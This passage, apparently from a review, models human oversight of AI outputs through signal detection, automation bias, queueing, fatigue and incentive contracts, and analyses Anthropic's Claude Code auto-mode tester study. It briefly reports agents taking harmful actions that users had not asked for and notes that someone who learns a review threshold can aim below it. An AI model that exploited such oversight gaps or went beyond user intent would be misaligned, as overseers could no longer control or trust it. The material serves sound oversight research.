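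A detection rate of 10% would look like negligence in an audit. Telling the overseer to concentrate wouldn't raise it, but changing the stakes or giving her better evidence would. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, k returns to 1 and she should catch 84% of faulty outputs again, though she would also make those 157 refusals. If the two errors are equally bad but better evidence raises d′ to 3, she would catch 49% at the 1% base rate. If developers make an AI system more reliable without making its remaining faults easier to spot, a rational overseer will therefore catch a smaller share of them.

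### What people do when targets are rare

Psychologists have studied this mostly with visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search in which 1–30% of displays contained a target with one in which about half did. When targets were rare, people's criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 2.1). Their sensitivity did not change reliably (a difference of 0.13, with an interval that includes zero). Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices.

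The direction of this result is well supported, but its size is less certain. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which may mean that journals favoured striking results, and fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Most experiments put targets in 2–5% of displays and very few went below 1%, but real screening does. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts breast cancer at three or four cases per thousand women screened in North America.

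The shift was about one standard deviation larger when experimenters told people after each trial whether they had been right than when they gave no feedback. Caruso and colleagues suggest that a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers teaches people that targets are rare. Many overseers get no such confirmation, so experiments with feedback may overstate how far overseers' criterion would rise. In some tasks where people sort items into categories without feedback, the criterion moves the other way, and people start to count milder cases as targets when clear ones become scarce. An engineer who rarely sees a dangerous request might then begin to refuse requests that are only untidy.

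In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce misses. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of displays. The researchers added 50 extra displays with feedback to one block of trials. For some students, the extra displays were scattered through the block and all contained a T. For others, they were grouped in the middle and half contained a T. Both versions raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2% and did not rise detectably, so Becker and colleagues attribute the gain to sensitivity rather than a change in criterion. A modest change in criterion would be hard to detect with false alarms so close to zero, but an eye-tracking experiment in the same paper supports their interpretation. In that experiment, the added targets drew people's eyes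 towards similar-looking items without changing the criterion or the number of items they inspected.

When students searched for two different letters, adding targets mainly helped them find the letter that was added more often. Planting known faults (seeded errors) among an overseer's cases may therefore make her better at catching those kinds of fault but not much better at catching others.

In the first experiment, students also took longer to answer "no target" in the blocks with added displays, about 3.0 seconds against 2.8. The basic theory covers how much evidence a searcher demands but omits her decision about when to stop looking, and if she stops early she has less evidence to judge. An overseer reading a long code change also decides when to stop, so rare faults could in principle lower her d′ as well as raise her criterion, although the pooled experiments found no reliable effect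 on sensitivity.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues ran the experiment that started this line of work. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, they found that misses rose from 7% to 30% when targets fell from 50% of displays to 1%. If false alarms in the 50% condition were also 7%, then d′ was about 3, and an ideal detector that treats misses and false alarms as equally bad would miss just over half of the targets at 1%. On that assumption, people adjusted in the same direction as an ideal detector would, but by much less.

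### Attention that fades

A vigilance decrement is a decline in detection as a person keeps watch for longer. It differs from the base-rate effect because the proportion of faults stays the same while the watcher gets worse at noticing them. The simplest model is a d′ that falls over time, whereas rare faults raise the criterion.

A fall in the hit rate alone doesn't show whether the overseer's sensitivity (d′) has dropped or her criterion (c) has risen. Suppose the engineer starts her shift with d′ = 2 and a midway criterion (c = 0), catching 84% of faulty requests, and ends it catching 69%. If her d′ has dropped to 1 with c still at 0, her false-alarm rate has risen from 16% to 31%. If she has only raised her criterion, it has fallen to about 7%. An organisation that counts caught faults but not wrongly refused requests would not know whether to give her a break or change her incentives.

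Lapses complicate this further. Suppose she reads as well as ever but approves one request in five without looking. Her hits fall to 67% and her false alarms to 13%, and the formulas then give d′ = 1.6 and a higher criterion. Both numbers mislead, because neither her eyesight nor her standard of evidence has changed on the requests that she reads. A modeller who suspects lapses needs a separate parameter for them. (Fatigue that comes from the number of requests needs a model of workload too.)

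Findings about vigilance may also not apply to every kind of oversight. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that people in the classic vigilance experiments watched for brief signals, while a radiologist's image stays on the screen until she moves on. A deletion request that stays open until the overseer answers it is like the radiologist's image, while a scrolling live log is closer to the vigilance experiments and to the monitoring task that Bainbridge thought nobody could keep up for long.

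### Leaning on the machine's advice

Now suppose that a second AI system screens the agent's requests for the engineer and flags those it classifies as faulty. The engineer may then show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation while disregarding information that contradicts it. To measure this bias, we have to know how much weight the recommendation deserves.

Suppose half of the requests are faulty, and the screener also has a d′ of 2 but uses different information from the engineer's. The screener is right 84% of the time. After a flag, the odds of a fault are about 5 to 1, so the engineer should lower her criterion from 1 to about 0.2. Without a flag, she should raise it to about 1.8. If she does this, she is right 90% of the time, compared with 84% alone. But she is right 97% of the time when the screener is right and only 57% when it is wrong. Even a perfectly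 rational overseer does much worse with bad advice, because she can't tell which advice is bad. In this model, automation bias means moving the two criteria further apart than the screener's reliability warrants. If the advice also makes her stop looking at the evidence, her own d′ falls too.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports the most recent experiment to separate the two parameters. Benk and Miller gave 290 people in the United Kingdom sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present among them. Some participants worked alone. Others got recommendations, with or without additional material, from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Another group could explore the evidence with the system's help but got no recommendation. Every group that received recommendations accepted themes on less evidence than people working alone, with c lower by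 0.19 to 0.34. The group that could explore the evidence without recommendations didn't differ reliably from people working alone. Neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed significantly between groups, so a study that measured only accuracy would have missed the change in c.

A "hit" in this experiment is finding a theme that is there, which is not the same as catching an AI error. Benk and Miller also report one overall criterion per group, without separating trials by what the AI recommended, so we can't tell from the result whether people gave the advice too much weight. They found that knowledge of the task improved sensitivity without affecting the criterion, and inferred that experts are as susceptible as novices. But their participants were lay people with varying knowledge of word puzzles, and each made only 20 judgements.

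An overseer needs some idea of an AI system's error rate to place her criteria well. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) compared participants who were given information about AI errors with others who were not. At the end, 93% of the informed group and 82% of the others said they had noticed errors. Their estimates of the error rate, 24% and 21%, did not differ significantly. The information seems to have made people more aware that the AI made errors, but it had no clear effect on how often they thought it did.

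*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect of wrong advice among 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories, and saw a suggested category for each that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

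These falls are large, but we would expect part of each even from a rational radiologist, especially after ten correct suggestions in a row. How much is bias depends on how well the radiologists would have done without the AI, and we can't learn that by comparing how they did when its suggestions were right and when they were wrong. The experiment does show that having a radiologist sign off does little to protect a patient from a wrong suggestion, at least when the radiologist trusts the source. The percentages may not carry over to practice, because the researchers simulated the AI and chose its error rate.

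### How much the person contributes

If the overseer mostly does what the AI recommends, how much does she add? Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure this as her share of the uncertainty in the final decision. They use entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A decision that could go either way with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that we can predict with certainty has 0. When the person has the last word, her responsibility is

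Resp = S(X | Y) / S(X)

where X is her decision, Y is the machine's classification, S(X) is the entropy of her decision and S(X | Y) is the entropy that remains once we know the classification. If she always follows the machine, nothing remains and she scores 0. If her decisions are independent of it, she scores 1.

In the screener example, the engineer refuses 88% of flagged requests and 12% of the others. Her decision has an entropy of 1 bit before we know whether the request was flagged and about 0.52 bits after, so her responsibility is 52%. "Responsibility" here means causal contribution and does not measure blame or quality. An engineer who ignored the screener and tossed a coin would score 100%, so a regulator could not ensure good oversight by setting a minimum score.

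Douer and Meyer apply the model to an autonomous weapon system with a human operator. They assume a rational operator who knows exactly how good the machine is and whose information is uncorrelated with the machine's. If the machine is also set to weight outcomes as the operator does, her responsibility depends largely on the ratio of their sensitivities (d′). It drops below 20% when the machine's d′ is more than double hers, and is close to zero at three times. This holds even if she has a formal right to overrule the machine, because she seldom has good reason to use it.

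The exception is a machine set to weigh false alarms and misses very differently from the operator. She should then rely on it less, even if it is far more sensitive than she is. In one case, her responsibility rises from under 10% to 40–50% when the machine's threshold and hers differ by a factor of more than ten. Douer and Meyer also find that requiring the operator to authorise each action gives the same score as merely allowing her to abort it. That result depends on leaving time out of the model, and the two arrangements are very different for the engineer who has sixty seconds to refuse a deletion.

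*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments that tested whether people behave this way. The participants were students in Tel Aviv, 60 in the first experiment and 30 in the second. They inspected factory items shown as rectangles. Defective items made up 40% of the total and were longer on average. A red or green light showed an automated system's classification of each item. The researchers set each participant's d′ at either 1 or 2.3 by changing how much the lengths of defective and intact items overlapped. Each participant did 100 trials with each of two systems, and the first 50 counted as practice.

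| Participant's d′ | System's d′ | System's threshold | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 1 | Same as participant's best | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | Same | 47% | 60% |
| 1 | 1 | Same | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | Same | 12% | 46% |
| 1 | 2.3 | Same (second experiment) | 12% | 43% |
| 1 | 2.3 | Much lower, many false alarms | 73% | 85% |

Predicted and measured responsibility correlated at 0.98 across the six conditions. The model gets the pattern right, including the odd prediction that people rely less on an excellent system with a different threshold. But it greatly underestimates how much weak judges with a strong system contribute. They should have left nearly everything to the system, and they contributed more than three times as much as they should have. This made the results worse. In the first experiment, person and system together reached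 a d′ of 2.0, while the system alone had 2.3, so these participants would have done better by always following its light.

Douer and Meyer conclude that the weaker participants overestimated their own ability, which looks like the opposite of automation bias. The results may differ because Dratsch and colleagues first gave the radiologists a run of perfect advice, whereas Douer and Meyer's students saw the system make mistakes from the start and received feedback after every trial. Neither situation closely resembles an engineer's, so a modeller can't assume that an overseer will trust an AI system too much or too little without considering her earlier experience with it.

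Participants also rated their own contribution on seven-point scales. Average ratings correlated closely with measured responsibility across conditions (0.94). In the first experiment, the weaker participants' average fell from 4.3 with the poor system to 2.5 with the good one. The ratings show that people felt less responsible where they contributed less, but not whether somebody who contributed 46% felt that she had contributed 46%. The system's perceived quality influenced the ratings more than the measured contribution did. An overseer might therefore feel less responsible than she should if the AI system seems better than it is.

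An average over many decisions is little help in judging a single accident, so Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, add two measures for single decisions. The first is the person's share in forming the information behind the decision, and the second is how reasonable her choice was given that information. They calculate the second with the Boltzmann formula from the off-switch game. In their example, a system raises an alert, but the person's own evidence points strongly the other way, and the two combined leave an 8% chance that the alert is right. She overrules it, but the alert was right. By their measures, she supplied 79% of the information, and her choice was still entirely reasonable. An incident report would record a miss, although a better overseer with the same evidence would also have overruled the alert.

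### Where the assumptions fail

The formula for d′ assumes that faulty and sound outputs vary equally in how suspicious they look. Faulty outputs may well vary more, since some faults are obvious and others are almost impossible to notice. Suppose the faulty outputs' average is still 2 but their spread is twice that of the sound ones. The formula then gives a d′ of 1.5 at a criterion of 1 and about 2.7 at a criterion of 3.3. An analyst who compared these values would wrongly conclude that the overseer is better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones when she requires stronger evidence. Measuring her at several criteria would reveal the problem.

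The theory also assumes that each case is drawn independently from the same two distributions. The engineer's false belief about nightly backups breaks that assumption, since her d′ may be 2 over all requests but zero for deletions of this kind. The ResQu model also assumes that the person and the machine use uncorrelated information. If an engineer judges a request from the agent's own summary, their information is strongly correlated, and her agreement adds much less than the model predicts.

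Every formula here requires knowing which outputs were faulty. The experimenters knew because they drew the rectangles. In ordinary oversight, a faulty output usually becomes known if the engineer refuses it, but it may stay hidden for months or permanently if she approves it. An organisation that counts only the misses it later discovers will overestimate her detection rate, especially for the subtlest faults.

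## Workload, waiting and fatigue

Signal detection theory deals with one judgement at a time. It assumes that an engineer's d′ is the same whether she gets four requests an hour or forty, and that she looks at each request as soon as it arrives. Models of workload drop one or both assumptions. Most come from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, and they model in detail how long an answer takes, but not whether it is right.

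### The overseer as a server

In queueing theory, the overseer is a server, like a clerk at a counter. Requests arrive at an average rate of λ per hour, and she can handle μ per hour. Her utilisation, ρ = λ/μ, is the share of her time she spends reviewing. While λ is greater than μ, the backlog grows.

The simplest model assumes that requests arrive at random, independently of each other, and that review times are random too, with many short reviews and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). The average wait before she starts on a request is then

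W = ρ/(μ − λ)

Suppose the engineer can handle 20 requests an hour. If 15 arrive each hour, the average wait is 9 minutes. If 19 arrive, it is 57 minutes, so about a quarter more work makes the wait six times as long. Requests sometimes arrive in clumps, and she can only work through a clump in her spare time. At 15 an hour she has room for five extra requests an hour, but at 19 she has room for one. She can't work ahead in quiet periods because the next requests haven't arrived yet.

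The 57-minute wait is a long-run average, and a queue this close to capacity takes days of continuous work to approach it. An engineer would see shorter waits if she started every morning with an empty queue, but not if the previous day's backlog carried over.

### Several reviewers and a deadline

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for building legal and other limits into the software that runs AI agents, uses the version of this model in which several reviewers share one queue. With n reviewers, the average wait is

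W = P/(nμ − λ)

where P is the chance that all of them are busy when a request arrives. The table compares one reviewer with two, each handling 20 requests an hour.

| Requests per hour | Utilisation, one reviewer | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes | 12 seconds |
| 15 | 75% | 9 minutes | 29 seconds |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes | 46 seconds |
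| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes | 52 seconds |

Besanson then compares the average wait, W, with the action's reversibility window, the time within which someone can still undo the action without growing losses. If W is longer than this window, the reviewer's answer comes too late to count as oversight, however good it is. The remedies are to hire more reviewers, escalate earlier, block that kind of action outright, or refuse any request that nobody has answered in time.

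In Besanson's worked example, an AI agent places orders for a company. Any order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager to review it, and the system refuses it if no answer comes. With a single reviewer who gets 15 requests an hour, the average wait is 540 seconds, which is within the limit. But waits vary so much that about 11% of requests would time out before anyone looked at them, even if timed-out requests leave the queue and shorten the wait for the others. A modeller therefore needs the share of requests that miss the deadline as well as the average wait.

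The coding agent that deletes a folder after sixty seconds without an answer instead allows actions by default. At 15 requests an hour, it would go ahead with about 69% of its requests before anyone had read them. Besanson rightly argues that allowing actions by default makes an escalation rule useless under load. However, refusing by default is safe only where doing nothing is safe.

Besanson also recommends telling the agent the rules in advance, so that it proposes fewer actions that need a decision. This is supposed to help more than hiring when the queue is nearly full, but whether it does depends on the size of the team. For one reviewer with 19 requests an hour, halving the requests cuts the average wait to 2.7 minutes, while adding a second reviewer cuts it to 52 seconds. In a team of twenty, halving the requests would reduce the wait far more than adding one person.

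Besanson mentions that too many escalations make operators less reliable, but the formula for W does not include an error rate. A reviewer who approves everything unread has a very high μ and almost no queue, so she gets the best score on this measure. Anyone who uses waiting time to judge oversight has to measure accuracy separately.

### When a busy reviewer should stop checking

An error that escapes review can also come back as more work. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that checks AI drafts and later repairs the faults it missed. They use a more general formula for the average wait:

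W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × average time per task

Here v measures how much the time per task varies (its variance divided by the square of its average). When v = 1, this formula gives the same waits as the earlier one.

In one of their examples, a task takes about an hour by hand, with little variation (v = 0.1). Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts need repairs, which take about 2.3 hours on average. The average time per task falls to 0.85 hours, while v rises to 1.25. If a task arrives every two hours, the average wait rises from 33 minutes to 42, although each task takes less of the team's time. The AI drafts shorten the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, because a team working by hand is then so close to overload that any time saved shortens the wait a great deal. Tasks that arrive in bursts, as they do around deadlines, lengthen the waits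 further.

This calculation works only if the team that misses a fault also repairs it. If customers or another department deal with the consequences, the reviewers' workload looks light because they miss so much.

Bartolucci and Vivo go on to work out which drafts a busy reviewer should check at all. Suppose a quick look tells her that a draft contains an error with probability π. An error that escapes costs K. An hour of review costs θ, because other tasks wait in the meantime. After r hours of review, the chance that an error remains is πe^(−κr), where κ measures how good she is at checking. She should choose r to make the total cost as small as possible:

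θr + Kπe^(−κr)

At the very start, review reduces the expected loss at a rate of κKπ per hour. It is worth starting only if that rate is more than θ, which means that π has to be above

π* = θ/(κK)

Above this threshold, she should review for (1/κ) × ln(π/π*) hours, which lowers the remaining chance of an error to exactly π*. The threshold is therefore both the highest risk she passes without reading and the risk left in every draft she reads.

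θ depends on the queue. Longer reviews lengthen the queue, which makes the reviewer's time more valuable and so leads her to shorten her reviews. Bartolucci and Vivo solve for the θ at which these effects are consistent. In their example (κ = 2, K = 2), when risky drafts become more common but the total number of drafts stays the same, the value of an hour of her time rises from 0.43 to 1.32, and the threshold rises from 0.106 to 0.329. For a draft that looks 60% likely to contain an error, her review time falls from 52 minutes to 18, and the chance that an error remains rises from 11% to 33%.

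This reviewer checks least thoroughly when the drafts are worst because that minimises the total cost, not because she is tired or careless. Telling her to be more careful would only move the damage to the tasks waiting behind. The model suggests that a drop in review time is not always a lapse of attention. But the result is a calculation without data from real reviewers, and it assumes that her first impression of the risk is correct. The engineer who believes there are nightly backups would give a dangerous deletion a π near zero and pass it unread even on a quiet day. Bartolucci and Vivo also note that anyone who learns the threshold can aim just below it, and they suggest checking some drafts at random.

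### AI that becomes less reliable

Software can also make this choice before a request reaches anyone. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, consider a controller that sees each task's risk score, the length of the human queue and the current reliability of the AI. Reliability drifts: in a bad period, the same risk score means a higher expected loss. The controller escalates a task if

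expected loss from automating it ≥ cost of a review + cost of making the queue one task longer

The last term provably grows with the backlog. The longer the queue, the riskier a task has to be before the controller sends it to a person.

Drift has two opposing effects on the threshold. The AI's errors do more harm, which is a reason to escalate more. But if the bad period is likely to last, many more tasks will soon need a person, which is a reason to save the reviewers' time. Wang and Rachev show that the threshold falls during drift if the first effect is always at least as large as the second. They settle the main question about drift, which effect is larger, by assuming that this condition holds. They consider the condition typical of fields such as fraud detection and healthcare, where a missed error does far more harm than a delay.

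Their result about capacity does not depend on this assumption. Suppose the organisation limits how much risk it will automate, so that every task above the limit has to go to a person. If those tasks arrive faster than the team can handle them, on average over good and bad periods, then either the queue grows without end or the controller breaks the limit. No choice of threshold prevents this, so the organisation needs more reviewers or fewer tasks.

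Wang and Rachev also simulated a content moderation service with ten tasks a minute and five reviewers who each handle 1.2 a minute. (They give the team's capacity as 7.5 a minute, but 5 × 1.2 is 6.) The best policy cost 26 per minute and had a severe error rate of 2.5%, compared with 58 and 41% for a single fixed threshold. However, the fixed threshold seems to have been far too high, which weakens the comparison. On average only 0.22 tasks were with the reviewers, so it sent them almost nothing. With the costs and rates that Wang and Rachev state, a fixed threshold that escalates about half of the tasks would cost roughly 22 per minute, less than their best policy. A more informative comparison is with a policy that follows the backlog but ignores drift, which cost 27 and had a severe error rate of 4.7%. Accounting for drift therefore lowered the cost only slightly but nearly halved the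 severe errors.

Wang and Rachev explicitly assume that human service is perfect and constant. They compare the human queue to a risk-free asset in an investor's portfolio, and they advise sending it far more work during bad periods. With an ideal overseer, this would only cause delays. But if reviewers make more errors as they get busier, the advice could fail when the organisation depends on them most.

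### Letting accuracy fall with load

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models reviewer fatigue. A guard, made up of an AI model and some fixed rules, gives each action of a coding agent a risk score and escalates the action if the score is high enough. Turan tried it on 125 actions, most of them chosen to be hard, and labelled 42 of them safe and 83 dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Turan counts allowing an action that should be blocked as 50 times as bad as a needless escalation. If the reviewer never tires, the best policy by this measure is to escalate almost everything.

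The tiring reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is her capacity. With C = 25, she is perfect for the first 25 reviews and then loses two percentage points with each one. She catches half of the dangerous actions around the 50th review, and from the 65th onwards she catches one in five. A dangerous action gets through if the guard allows it or if she misses it.

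| Capacity (reviews) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything is worse than escalating at the best rate in every row. With a capacity of 25, it lets 57% of dangerous actions through, compared with 42% at the best rate. Even at the best rate, the reviewer receives 80 actions, more than three times her capacity, because the guard is too weak to handle more of them.

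Fatigue alone doesn't produce this result, although Turan presents it as a direct consequence of assuming a reviewer who tires. The reviewer's accuracy never drops below 0.2, so each extra review can only increase the number of dangerous actions she catches. If the guard picked actions at random, escalating all of them would be best. Escalating fewer helps because the guard's scores are somewhat better than chance. Actions with low scores are more often harmless, so removing them lets the dangerous ones reach her earlier, while she is less tired. The model therefore supports cutting escalations only to the extent that the guard's scores separate harmless actions from dangerous ones.

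Turan assumed the fatigue curve, choosing the slope, floor and capacities without fitting them to anyone's behaviour, and says that the result needs a human study. No human reviewers took part. Three AI personas stood in for people, but only to measure how much reviewers agree about which actions are risky. Although they agreed moderately, one called 87 of the 125 actions safe and another only 45, so the number of actions counted as dangerous depends on the reviewer.

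The curve also omits time. The reviewer's count of past reviews never goes down, so in the model she is as tired after 65 reviews spread over a month as after 65 in a morning. The queueing models track time but assume her accuracy is constant. Combining the two would require knowing how quickly people recover and how attention fades during a long watch, even when few requests come in.

### A test with more than a thousand people

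The best available data on how people review an agent's actions come from Anthropic, which has a product to promote. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user by default before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces that a classifier, an AI model that checks each action, will replace most of these prompts. To support the change, Anthropic compared the classifier with people.

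It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which served as a seeded error. (Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.)

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. Using both would have stopped 943, because the testers stopped only 6 that the classifier would have allowed. The share that testers stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

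The fall fits the idea of a tiring reviewer, but the starting point doesn't fit Turan's curve. Turan's reviewer begins at 100%, while these testers began at about 17%, so most of their misses had nothing to do with how many prompts they had already seen that day. Giving them fewer prompts might return them to 17%, which is still very poor oversight. The fall may also partly reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points, and people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

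The 13.6% may not carry over to ordinary work. The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than an engineer on her company's server, although knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused harmless commands, so we can't calculate their d′. If they refused 3% of them, as ordinary users of Claude Code do, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5, meaning that they were poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones and needed strong evidence before refusing. The same figures would fit people who read about one prompt in nine carefully and approve nearly all the others without reading them. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because a clearer prompt helps only if people read it.

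Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand and in 2.4% of those that used the classifier. This is weaker evidence, because users may choose their mode according to the task and because an AI model graded the harm.

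Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In these cases it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The same account calls replacing manual review with the classifier "arguably a regression" for somebody who carefully checks every action, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment shows that the classifier beats people who review as these testers did, but how it compares with a rested expert who reads everything is an open question.

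### What approval rates can show

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that many approve by reflex. The experiment gives that some support, but the approval rate by itself does not. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect overseer approves 99% of requests, which is more than someone who refuses 3% at random and misses about 97% of the dangerous ones.

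Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they don't simply agree to everything. But people reject plans for many reasons, such as preferring to build the feature another way, and a command to list the files in a folder gives them much less to disagree with. Some of the difference between 39% and 3% would therefore exist even if users read every word.

Users also change which requests they see. About half of the active users of the command-line version have written a rule that lets some commands through without a prompt, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. Commands allowed this way are not counted as approvals. A careful user who exempts only harmless commands would see a riskier set of prompts and should refuse more of them, while a careless user might see no prompts and so refuse nothing. To find out who is paying attention,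 an organisation has to measure how often people stop the requests they ought to stop, which requires planting known faults or checking a sample of approvals afterwards.

In a study of Claude Code use that Anthropic published in February 2026, experienced users gave the agent full automatic approval more often than newer users did, but also interrupted it more. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a newsletter article about the study, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. The study's text, reprinted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reports that users with around ten sessions interrupt 5% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with about 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step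 in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something needs correcting.

That explanation is plausible and gives another reason not to equate automatic approval with inattention. But it doesn't show that experienced users catch more of the dangerous actions, because people also interrupt to give feedback or because they have changed their minds, and someone who no longer approves each step has more left to correct later. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more sceptical interpretation of the same study, stressing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

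Interrupting also requires enough time to act. Anthropic found that the median turn lasts about 45 seconds and the longest 0.1% last more than 45 minutes. An engineer who is watching can stop a long job that is going in the wrong direction, but not a deletion that finishes in under a second. She has to approve or reject that kind of action beforehand, or have a backup.

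## Effort, pay and loss of skill

An engineer with plenty of time may still approve a request without reading it, because reading takes effort and nearly every request is harmless. Economists model this by letting the overseer choose how hard to check. Bartolucci and Vivo's reviewer also makes this choice, but she minimises her team's total loss. In the models below, the overseer considers only what she herself gains or loses, and she may check too little even if she is rested, competent and perfectly rational.

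### Paying people to check

In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described what they call the human-AI contracting paradox. If an employer pays people by results, keeping them attentive costs more as the AI's errors become rarer.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose checking an output costs the worker $1 worth of effort and catches 80% of errors, and the employer pays a bonus for each error she catches. If a share p of outputs is wrong, checking earns her 0.8 × p × bonus on average, so it is worth her while only if

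bonus ≥ $1/(0.8p)

The bonus has to be at least $12.50 when 10% of outputs are wrong, and at least $1,250 when 0.1% are wrong.

The larger bonus doesn't raise the employer's average spending, because the employer pays it a hundred times less often. In both cases the employer spends an average of $1 per output, which is what checking costs the worker. But each caught error now costs the employer $1,250, so the employer should let an error through if it would do less damage than that.

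The employer pays much more if it sees only whether the final output is correct, because it then has to pay for every correct output. Checking raises the worker's chance of payment by only 0.8p, so the payment still has to be $12.50 or $1,250, but she now collects it on almost every output. At an error rate of 0.1%, the employer pays nearly $1,250 per output for a dollar's worth of checking, and almost all of that money is for work the AI did.

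According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational manager may respond by delaying the AI, letting it run unchecked, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The summary also recommends AI whose weak spots are predictable. Suppose the AI errs on 0.1% of outputs, but 90% of those errors fall within a recognisable 1% of the outputs. The error rate in that group is then 9%, and a bonus of about $14 per caught error is enough to make checking that group worthwhile.

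Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find a similar effect in investment work. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the employer has to pay her more to get her to make an effort.

### Incentive collapse and seeded errors

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. The AI's output is wrong with probability p. The worker chooses an effort e, which costs her c(e) and gives her a probability q(e) of correcting a wrong output, so the final output is correct with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). Each extra unit of effort costs her more and raises q(e) by less than the one before. If she cares only about her average pay, and that pay rises in proportion to her correct outputs, then keeping her effort above a given level costs the employer at least C/p per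 output, where C is a constant that depends on that level.

Random spot checks don't help, because the AI is usually right on the checked outputs too. Yin and colleagues also consider more complicated rules, such as bonuses for high overall accuracy or for agreeing with other workers. They show that any rule based only on which outputs were correct must pay the same kind of worker at least C × log(1/p), with a different constant C. This minimum still grows without limit as p falls, but much more slowly than 1/p. When p falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p rises a hundredfold and log(1/p) only threefold.

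The conclusion that costs grow without limit seems to hold only if each payment depends on a fixed number of outputs. Suppose the employer in the simplified case pays a bonus only for a run of outputs with no errors. This costs about $1.74 per output with runs of 10 at a 10% error rate, and about $1.82 with runs of 1,000 at a 0.1% error rate. But somebody has to check whether all 1,000 outputs are correct, which is the work the employer wanted the worker to do.

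A fine of $1,250 for each error she lets through would give her the same incentive and cost her only 25 cents per output on average. Yin and colleagues rule this out by assuming that pay can't be negative. That seems reasonable, since few people would take a job with such fines, although the threat of dismissal works a little like a fine.

Their own remedy is to plant seeded errors, which they call sentinel tasks. The employer makes the AI's output wrong on a random share ρ of tasks and pays a bonus b whenever the worker corrects one. If she cares only about average pay, she raises her effort until

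ρ × b × q′(e) = c′(e)

The left side is the extra bonus money she earns from a little more effort, and the right side is the cost to her of that effort. The AI's own error rate appears on neither side. In the simplified case, with errors seeded in 2% of outputs, a bonus of $62.50 is enough however rarely the AI errs by itself. The bonuses cost an average of $1 per output.

The remedy needs several assumptions:

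- The worker knows the seeding rate, the bonus and how much her effort helps, and responds rationally.
- She can't recognise a seeded error without checking the output.
- The employer knows the right answer to every seeded task.
- All workers have the same known relationship between effort and accuracy.

The second assumption is probably the hardest to meet, because seeded errors may look artificial. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that people have already corrected, but an employer needs a stock of these. Seeded errors must also resemble the errors that matter, since a bonus for spotting wrong file names gives the engineer no reason to check for backups.

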